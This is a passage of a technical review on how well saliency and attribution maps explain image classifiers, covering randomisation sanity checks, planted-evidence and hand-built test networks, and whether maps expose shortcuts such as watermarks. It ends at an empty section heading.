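A coin toss achieves exactly 1. So without further knowledge of the model, no rule for reading a complete and linear map has a better guarantee than guessing. This applies both to choosing whether to raise or lower a feature to get a different decision and to judging whether the model is sensitive to a feature at all. An attribution score of zero therefore does not show that the model ignores the feature.

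The theorem establishes that least favourable cases exist, but the models people actually train might not be among them. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a very simple family of one-feature curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time, which is poor but better than chance. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tried both tasks, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

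The image result is less damaging than the results on tables, because its features were single pixels. Few people want to know how one pixel affects the answer, and a map could get single pixels wrong and still identify the right region. With tables, people do use SHAP to decide which entry in an application matters.

The theorem still allows attributions to succeed in some cases. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For any model that has a gradient, the gradient gives the correct answer about a small enough change, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they also depend on how the model behaves far away at the baseline. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the worked example, a score for the pair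 can represent the product x₁ × x₂ in a way that no two separate scores could.

The most general solution is to test the model directly. To find out whether a classifier responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for any model whose output cannot change too abruptly, and that the chance of missing a real effect falls with each trial. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open search.

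A deletion test also queries the model directly, and the theorem is not evidence against it. The curve accurately records how the model responds when parts of the input turn grey. To find out how the model would respond if the dog were standing on snow, a user has to give it an image of the dog on snow.

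## Do maps pass tests in which the experimenter controls the model?

Deletion tests change only the input, so nobody knows what the correct map would have been. An experimenter can also control the model. One way is to destroy what the model has learned and check that the map changes too. Another is to build the data or the network so that only certain parts of the input can matter, then check whether the map highlights them.

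### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. A map that explains the network should change, because the weights hold everything the network has learned.

They started at the output of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, randomising the top layer and making a map. They then randomised the block below it as well and made another map, and so on in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. They compared each map with the trained network's map by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

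Replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but not the maps from guided backpropagation or guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. In these unchanged maps, the random network gave the same sharp picture of a bird as the trained one.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird stayed visible after several blocks were random. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored but fell to about zero almost at once when they were included. The formula xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ explains why. If the gradient is random, the product is still large where the input is large and zero where the input is zero. A handwritten digit on a black background is zero everywhere except along the strokes, so the map shows the digit whatever the weights are, and random weights scramble only the signs. People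 who display such maps without signs therefore see the part that doesn't depend on the model.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. They trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network of the same architecture. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a map that stays the same after the shuffle cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again changed in sign but kept the digit's shape.

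### The likeness to an edge detector

An edge detector, one of the model-free controls in the ROAR test, marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps and found that some were strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A clean outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network used the bird, so a viewer could easily mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

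Adebayo and colleagues worked out where the edges in a gradient map come from in a network with a single layer. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that link it to neighbouring positions with a positive response. In a uniform area, the responses are all positive or all zero, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are positive and some are zero, so the gradient changes. The edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks, but they did not prove it.

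### Can the test rank methods?

Adebayo and colleagues meant the tests as a check to run before using a method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method whose maps change more under randomisation is not always better. They had noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient methods under randomisation. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 top-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies, these maps did clearly better than those from the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

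Noise is part of the explanation. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and maps of unrelated noise don't vary together. A method that ignored the model and drew new random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods in this test.

The rest of the explanation is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still marked facial features and the outline of a fish, and still left grass and water unmarked.

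Random weights also tend to preserve whatever was already prominent. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other. By their formula, when the strong group raises the next unit's input, the chance that the weak group raises it even more is only about 3%. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve still more. In ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the model had hardly changed. Binder and colleagues accept that maps should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass.

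Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which removes much of the map's noise. The gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation barely changed, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

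Their other version compares the entropy of the two maps' scores instead of comparing the maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The test score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network. If 90% of the scores are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the test score is about 1.1. Across four pairings of a network with a dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently the best. This version needs no similarity measure and takes little compute, but the bins contain no information about position. A map that moved from the dog to the sky and kept the same spread of scores would get zero, the same as a map that had not changed.

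### When the random network has the same correct map

A method can also fail these tests because of the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the standard digit images contain only the digit. A good map of a trained network covers the digit, but a random network may well respond to the digit too, since there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can then agree without any fault in the method. The same objection seems to apply to tests with shuffled labels, because a network that memorises pictures of digits can hardly use anything except the digits.

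Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should have different maps. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some pictures also contained a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. A third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label.

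Guided backpropagation, which failed the original test most clearly, passed on all of these tasks. Its maps highlighted the digit or the shape depending on the network. For the trained photograph classifier they highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both halves. The plain gradient did equally well. The evidence is a set of example maps, but a few clear ones are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The original finding still matters to anyone using ordinary photographs, because a guided-backpropagation map of a bird looks much the same whether the network is trained or random.

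Passing a randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising its model's weights greatly changed the maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But suppose a program computes the gradient map and then swaps its left and right halves. The swapped map changes with the weights exactly as much as the gradient map does, so it passes equally well, even though every score is on the wrong side of the picture.

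### Planting the evidence in the data

In Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, the experimenter knows which object determines the label, and so can also check whether a map is right. Zhou and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to existing datasets. They reassign labels so that the original content no longer predicts them well, then add a feature that does, such as a watermark. If the original content now allows at most 50% accuracy and the trained model reaches 95%, the model must be using the watermark, and a map that never marks it is wrong.

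High accuracy doesn't show how the model uses the planted feature, or whether it uses all of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, raise this objection to the test by Zhou and colleagues and to similar tests. A network that recognises squares perfectly may use whole squares, straight lines or only corners. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would leave the centre blank, and a test that scores maps by where the relevant objects were placed would give it a lower score for doing so.

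### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues therefore also build the network. In their main task, each picture contains patches of several colours on a fixed background, and the network must name the colour that covers the most pixels. They choose every weight themselves, so they know that the network recognises a set of colours and counts the pixels of each.

The colour detector uses only standard units. For whole numbers x and i, the expression

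I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To detect the number 5, the network subtracts "greater than 5" from "greater than 4", which leaves 1 only when x is exactly 5. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a further unit switches on only if all three match. Later layers add up the matching pixels. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small conventional image classifier.

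Every pixel in a patch has equal weight. The final step turns the counts into probabilities, so pixels of one colour lower the probability of the others. The correct map therefore has known positive and negative parts. Zhang and colleagues score a map by precision (the share of its total score that lies on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully it covers them). If only the first two of four pixels are relevant, a map that scores the four at 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 has a precision of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.2/2 = 0.6.

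The methods disagreed even on this network. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, correctly put its scores on the patches but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Its maps of real photographs have the same mixture of signs. Displaying the map without signs hides this fault, and the object then looks well outlined.

The built network also gives a new reason to distrust deletion tests. Zhang and colleagues added units that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the counting layers through random connections. The network treated its normal pictures exactly as before, but painting over a pixel in an unfamiliar colour now had unpredictable effects, as a grey square may in an ordinary classifier. They found that deletion tests were then an unreliable measure of faithfulness.

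The test still needs a baseline even though the weights are set by hand. It counts the patches as relevant and the background as irrelevant, but the background is irrelevant only because Zhang and colleagues chose its colour as the neutral value. Repainting a background pixel in the winning colour would raise that colour's count by one, just as erasing one of its patch pixels would lower the count by one.

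### Cutting regions off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, take a trained network and cut some of its connections. They start from an older test, the grid pointing game, which combines photographs of different classes into a grid and measures what share of the positive scores in a map for one class falls on the photograph of that class. With four photographs, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map 0.25. But the network's input is the whole grid, so its score for one breed of dog may rise because of another breed in the opposite corner. A map that marks both dogs would score lower on the test even though it may be right.

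In the DiFull test by Rao and colleagues, the score for one photograph in a grid of four cannot depend on the other three, because each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. If both show butterflies, a map that simply locates butterflies will mark both, although only one can affect the score. They made 2,000 maps with each method, using photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

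The gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and LRP were nearly perfect, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM marked both butterflies. To see why, suppose a filter responds with 1 to each butterfly and 0 to the other two photographs. The score depends only on the top-left photograph, so the gradient is, say, 4 there and 0 at the other three positions.

| Method | Weight given to the filter's response | Top-left butterfly | Bottom-right butterfly | Share on the right photograph |
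|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | the average gradient, 1, everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer-CAM | the gradient at each position | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Grad-CAM's averaging discards the information about which butterfly mattered. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average, avoided the mistake. RISE did poorly because its masks are random, which raises an irrelevant pixel's score whenever a mask leaves it visible together with a relevant one.

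These results partly reverse those of the randomisation test, where Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Both sets of results are correct. The gradient of a score with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero, so a method that only passes gradients backwards cannot attribute any of the score to that photograph, and its nearly perfect DiFull score was guaranteed. Such a score shows that a map excludes regions that cannot affect the model's score, but not that it ranks the remaining pixels correctly.

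In the ordinary grid test, with nothing cut, most of these methods did badly. Their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did well, but its task was easier because it normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients at that same layer, it found the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG19, even a pixel-level Integrated Gradients map beat Grad-CAM once it was heavily blurred. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage on photographs therefore comes largely from where in the network people apply it.

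### A video model in October 2026

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks. It studies VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers that read a clip patch by patch and update a fixed-size memory as they go. When the classifier reads this memory, it holds the sum of what each patch added, with each contribution weakened by every later step. The READ method computes each patch's term in that sum and estimates how much it raises the chosen class's score.

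They compared READ with Layer-CAM, Integrated Gradients and MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network. They also included two control maps, one that always marks the centre of the frame and one random. The table shows results for the middle-sized model on short clips of people handling objects.

| Map | Correlation with the map after randomising the weights | Correlation with the map for the runner-up class | Peak falls inside a box around a hand or object | Insertion area minus deletion area |
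|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.100 |
| Random control | 1.00 | 1.00 | 44% | −0.031 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 66% | 0.302 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | 70% | 0.217 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | 90% | 0.474 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | 81% | 0.390 |

All four methods pass the weight test easily, so it doesn't help choose between them. Of the four, Integrated Gradients did best on this test and worst on insertion and deletion. The random control fails only because Trędowicz and colleagues used the same random map throughout. If they had drawn a new one each time, the control would have scored about zero and appeared to pass, as Binder and colleagues warned.

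The centre control, which uses neither the model nor the video, put its peak inside a box in 70% of frames because people tend to film what they are handling in the middle of the picture. Integrated Gradients also scored 70%, and Layer-CAM scored lower. A localisation score of 70% might look good in a paper without this control.

The correlation between classes is harder to interpret because two similar actions may depend on the same hand and the same cup, so a high correlation with the map for the runner-up class is not necessarily a fault. Trędowicz and colleagues also compared each map with one for a class chosen at random. In that comparison, MambaLRP's correlation fell from 0.70 to about −0.09, which suggests that its maps had been similar because the classes were. Layer-CAM's correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.77 on all three datasets and all three model sizes, so its maps depend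 on the weights but hardly on the class they are supposed to explain.

Another check used clips of pure noise, in which no frame contains anything of interest. MambaLRP still gave higher scores to earlier frames, with a correlation of −0.72 between a frame's score and its position, while READ showed almost no such trend (+0.07). Trędowicz and colleagues treat this trend as a bias caused by the order in which the model reads the patches, because the first frame enters the memory last and fades least. But the model's output may therefore depend more on the first frame, and a faithful map should then show this. The evidence from removing and restoring whole frames is mixed. MambaLRP ranked the frames better than READ on the dataset in the table (0.184 against 0.154), but READ did better with this model on the other two datasets.

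Trędowicz and colleagues also transplanted parts of the model's internal state between clips. Each block of the network has a gate, a set of multipliers applied after the memory is read. When they ran one clip with the gates from another, the model predicted the other clip's class in about 90% of 40 pairs on each of two datasets. When they transplanted the settings that control the memory instead, this happened in at most 2% of pairs. They see the result as support for READ, because its calculation includes the gates. But READ treats the gates as fixed multipliers, so it does not trace which patches set them, and a map should do that if the gates largely decide the class.

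### From built models to ordinary ones

A failure on a model built for the test generalizes better than a success. People claim that methods such as DeepSHAP are suitable for any network of a broad type. Zhang and colleagues argue that a failure on one such network refutes this claim, whereas a pass establishes little about other networks.

But some failures depend on how the experimenter built the model. ResNets and many other image classifiers average the final grid of responses, so every position has the same gradient and Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. If an ordinary ResNet sees two butterflies, both affect its score, and a map that marks both is right. DiFull gives the positions different gradients, and Grad-CAM's averaging hides those differences. Rao and colleagues got similar results with DiPart, a milder version that keeps the separate classifiers but lets some information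 cross the borders between photographs. So the separate classifiers, which an ordinary ResNet lacks, seem to be enough to cause the failure. Grad-CAM's averaging does matter where position affects the gradient, as it can in earlier layers, and Grad-CAM localised poorly there in the ordinary grid test too.

Planted evidence is also simpler than most natural evidence. A coloured patch, a circle or a photograph in one corner has a clear boundary and can be relevant by itself. Ordinary classifiers combine overlapping features, some of which may be suppressors, like the second electrode in the worked example. A method could pass all of these tests and still give a misleading map when features interact. Someone who controls the input or the model can also distort a map deliberately, which none of these tests is designed to detect.

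Yona and Greenfeld suggest using partly artificial tasks to find out which method suits a particular job, rather than trying to rule methods out in general. An engineer with a chest X-ray classifier could add a small mark to some of the training images, retrain the same architecture so that it has to use the mark, and see which methods find it. The result would apply to that architecture and to small, local marks. It would be little help in choosing a method to find a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a difference in contrast between two scanners.

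## Can maps expose a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as the hospital's tag on an X-ray. A model that relies on one scores well only on data where the feature still predicts the label. In the tests with planted evidence, the experimenter knew which feature to look for. Someone who audits a finished model usually doesn't, so they would have to discover the shortcut from the maps alone.

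### The horse and the wolf

The belief that maps can expose unsuspected shortcuts comes largely from two cases. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP maps to examine a classifier that told horses from cars, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

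*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) points out that the watermark case leaves open why the map highlighted the watermark. The watermark went with the label, so people concluded that the map highlighted it because the model had learned the association. Checking this requires a map of the same picture for a second model, trained on data in which the watermark did not go with the label.

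### Models trained to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such comparisons with hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that the trained models had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal. They counted a model as sound if it did this with less than 10% of the images, whatever the signal and the class.

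They compared maps with SSIM, the index of image similarity used in the randomisation tests, in three ways:

- Known signal: they gave the faulty model an image containing the signal, and compared its map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- Unknown signal: they gave both models an image without the signal and compared the two maps. A high score is bad, because an auditor would see nothing unusual in the faulty model's map.
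- False alarm: they gave both models an image containing the signal and compared the two maps. A high score is again bad, because the sound model would look as guilty as the faulty one.

By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and more than 0.75 high similarity. These are the scores for the hand X-rays:

| Map | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
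|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps of the faulty model marked the tag when it was in the picture but did not mark the blur, even though the researchers had confirmed that the model relied on it. A blurred background has no outline and covers most of the image, so there is little for a heatmap to highlight.

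The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't show that a model is faulty if the signal is missing from the images an auditor looks at. But 0.37 is only weak similarity by their own rule, so the two maps did differ. To indicate a fault, they would have to differ more than the maps of two sound models would, and a score comparing one sound model with one faulty model can't show whether they did. An auditor also wouldn't have the sound model for comparison. The setting is rather pessimistic, though, since an auditor who has the training data can look at images that do contain the tag.

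False alarms matter most to such an auditor. In a further comparison, Adebayo and colleagues gave the sound model images with a tag and measured how closely its maps matched the ideal map for the faulty model. For the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps scored 0.76 and the faulty model's scored 0.71, so the gradient highlighted the tag at least as clearly when the model ignored it as when the model depended on it. With the other three methods, the faulty model's maps scored higher, but only slightly (0.76 against 0.73 for SmoothGrad, for example).

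They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some learned in advance that the model might rely on particular spurious signals. Each participant saw either SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions.

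| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are median ratings. No group that was unaware of the signals conclusively rejected the faulty model. The maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a reason to stop a deployment. More surprisingly, a warning about the signals did not lower the rating further for people who saw maps.

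The only group that rejected the faulty model had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It can show that the model responds to hospital tags if someone supplies pictures of tags. With only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of sound and faulty models looked alike. A variant called ACE proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

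### Cats, dogs and watermarks

Clark and colleagues also tested a watermark, under three conditions. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and laid a translucent logo with some text over the upper part of some of them. In the informative condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the uninformative condition, half of each had it. In the third condition, no training image had it. They trained 25 small convolutional networks for each condition, using five splits of the data and five random starts.

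The networks in the informative condition learned the shortcut. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
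| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

They then made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. Deconvolution is an older relative of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP scores from gradients. The others were Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, one of them with the same settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used. For each map, they ignored the signs of the scores and computed the ratio

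average score of a watermark pixel / average score of a pixel in the whole image

The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means that it receives about a quarter of the total score.

Different explanations of the horse case predict different results here. If maps highlight what is informative about the label, the ratio should be high only for networks trained with informative watermarks. If they highlight whatever the network uses, including suppressors, it should also be high in the uninformative condition, because a network may have to subtract the watermark to see the animal behind it. If they highlight anything new, it should be high only for networks that never saw a watermark in training. And if they highlight whatever stands out in the picture, it should be high in all three conditions. These are the ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

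| Map | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (control) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Brightness of the picture (control) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The ratio was high for all the networks when the picture had the watermark, and highest for those that had never seen one. For the same pictures without the watermark, it was between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, and whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the test picture,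 largely independently of the model.

In this experiment, the absence of a watermark was also evidence, because a picture without one was probably a cat. A network trained on informative watermarks could use the empty spot to recognize cats, but the maps gave that spot little more than an average score.

### Do the watermark maps misrepresent the models?

The results are better evidence about practice than about faithfulness. Watermarks affected even the networks trained without them, whose score fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test pictures had a watermark. It fell further, to 84.7, when most of the watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that a watermark pushed these networks towards "cat". A faithful map of such a network should therefore give the watermark some importance, so the high ratios in the last column are not clearly wrong.

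Something similar may be true of the uninformative condition. Those networks did about equally well with and without watermarks, but they may have done so by actively removing the watermark's effect. The model would then use the watermark even though it is uninformative, like the second electrode in the worked example.

The figure of 2% to 3% probably also understates the effect of training. The calculation appears to pool pictures with and without the watermark. Most of the variation in that pool comes from whether the watermark is present, and the pictures without one can show hardly any difference between the conditions. In the cat pictures, adding the watermark raised the LRP-αβ ratio by 1.10 when the watermark had been informative in training and by 0.79 when it had not. That is a real difference, and Clark and colleagues accept that what a model has learned plays some part.

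An auditor couldn't use this difference, though, because it shows up as an average over many pictures and only in comparison with a second set of networks trained on balanced data. Someone with a single model who sees a ratio of 1.9 on the watermark cannot tell whether the model relies on the watermark, cancels it or had no watermarks in its training data. An edge detector would have highlighted the watermark almost as strongly.

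Part of the cause was the colour scale. Clark and colleagues repeated everything with the scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did equally well. But in all three conditions, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ kept highlighting it.

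The choice of baseline can explain this. Gradient times input gives a watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and a gradient of g an attribution of 0.9g. On the reversed scale, the pixel's value is 0.1 and its gradient is −g, so it gets −0.1g, one ninth of the size, although the model treats the two pictures alike. Methods that use zero as the baseline compare the pixel with black on the original scale and with white on the reversed one, and a pale watermark is much closer to white. The watermark in the horse case was also pale, so the usual way of storing images may have helped the map to reveal it.

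A second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, used the lightness of the whole image as the shortcut. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned to rely on lightness so heavily that their score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when it no longer went with the class. Nearly all the maps gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The exception was deconvolution, which, as a good map should, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and only for the networks that had learned to use it.

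These experiments covered five methods that score individual pixels, all with default settings and on small convolutional networks. They did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion. The ratio also ignores the signs of the scores, so a watermark that counts for "dog" gets the same ratio as one that counts for "cat". And it doesn't show whether the animal scored higher than the watermark. The result can't yet be extended to every kind of map, but the methods tested include the one behind the best-known success.

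The watermark in the horse case was still a real discovery, because it was associated with the class. The map only suggested the shortcut, though, and checking such a suggestion takes separate evidence, such as counting how often the feature occurs in each class or pasting it into other pictures and watching the output.

### Starting from a mistake

Ordinary maps show only the image being classified. If a model misreads a new picture because of something it learned from watermarked training images, the watermark may not be in the new picture at all. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore make a map of the training image instead. They first measure how much a training image z affects the prediction for a test image z′:

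S(z, z′) = cos(∇L(z), ∇L(z′))

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which to change the model's weights to alter its error on z. If the directions for the training image and the test image agree, a step that improves the model on the first also improves it on the second, but if they are opposed, learning from the training image makes the test prediction worse. The map is the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels, so it marks the parts of that image responsible for its influence.

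The same training image can give different maps for different test images. For one training image that contained a person and a dog, the map marked whichever of the two the test image showed. Bacha and George report that the method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional maps did not expose. An auditor needs only a misclassified picture to begin and doesn't have to suspect a shortcut beforehand. But the last step is still a gradient map, which may highlight a bright patch in the training image for the same reasons that the maps of cats and dogs highlighted watermarks.

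### Sorting thousands of maps

Nobody can look at a map for every image in a large dataset, and a shortcut that affects one image in fifty is easy to miss in a small sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with a procedure called SpRAy, for "spectral relevance analysis". It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, for example everything the model calls a horse.
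2. Shrink the maps to a low resolution, so that small differences in position no longer matter.
3. Cluster the shrunken maps, so that maps with a similar layout end up together.
4. Look at a few images from each cluster and decide whether the model has a good reason to look there.

Suppose the attribution maps for 1,000 horse pictures form two clusters, one of 900 maps with high scores in the middle, where the horse usually is, and one of 100 maps with high scores in the bottom left corner. A person then needs to open only a few pictures from the small cluster to find the watermark. A repair method can also use the clusters as labels.

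SpRAy comes closest of these methods to what an auditor wants, because nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. However, the shortcut still has to appear in roughly the same place each time, and a person has to recognise it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adds that the clusters describe how the maps vary but do not separate evidence for the shortcut from evidence for the task.

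In the work with cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues also summarised the maps of 1,440 watermarked test pictures by computing the single pattern that accounts for most of the variation between them. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and training condition, including training without watermarks. A clustering procedure that works from the same maps could well put watermarked pictures in their own cluster whether or not the model relies on the watermark, so the person in the fourth step would have to test the model before calling the cluster a shortcut.

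### Testing a long list of suspects

A program can also test many named features, including ones that no auditor would think of. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that links pictures to words. Given a word such as "smiling", the program retrieves the 50 pictures that fit it best, finds and hides the matching region in each, and records how much the audited model's output changes. The word's score is the average change divided by its standard deviation.

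With this method, Tokas and colleagues found that several captioning models were more likely to describe a man when the picture contained a tie or a toaster, and a woman when it contained a cake or a hair dryer. An auditor might have suspected the tie, but probably not the toaster. Because the score measures a change in the model's output, an object doesn't score highly just for being bright. But hiding a region can disturb a model for other reasons, as the deletion tests showed. The method can find only features that can be named and located in the picture.

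### Comparing three models

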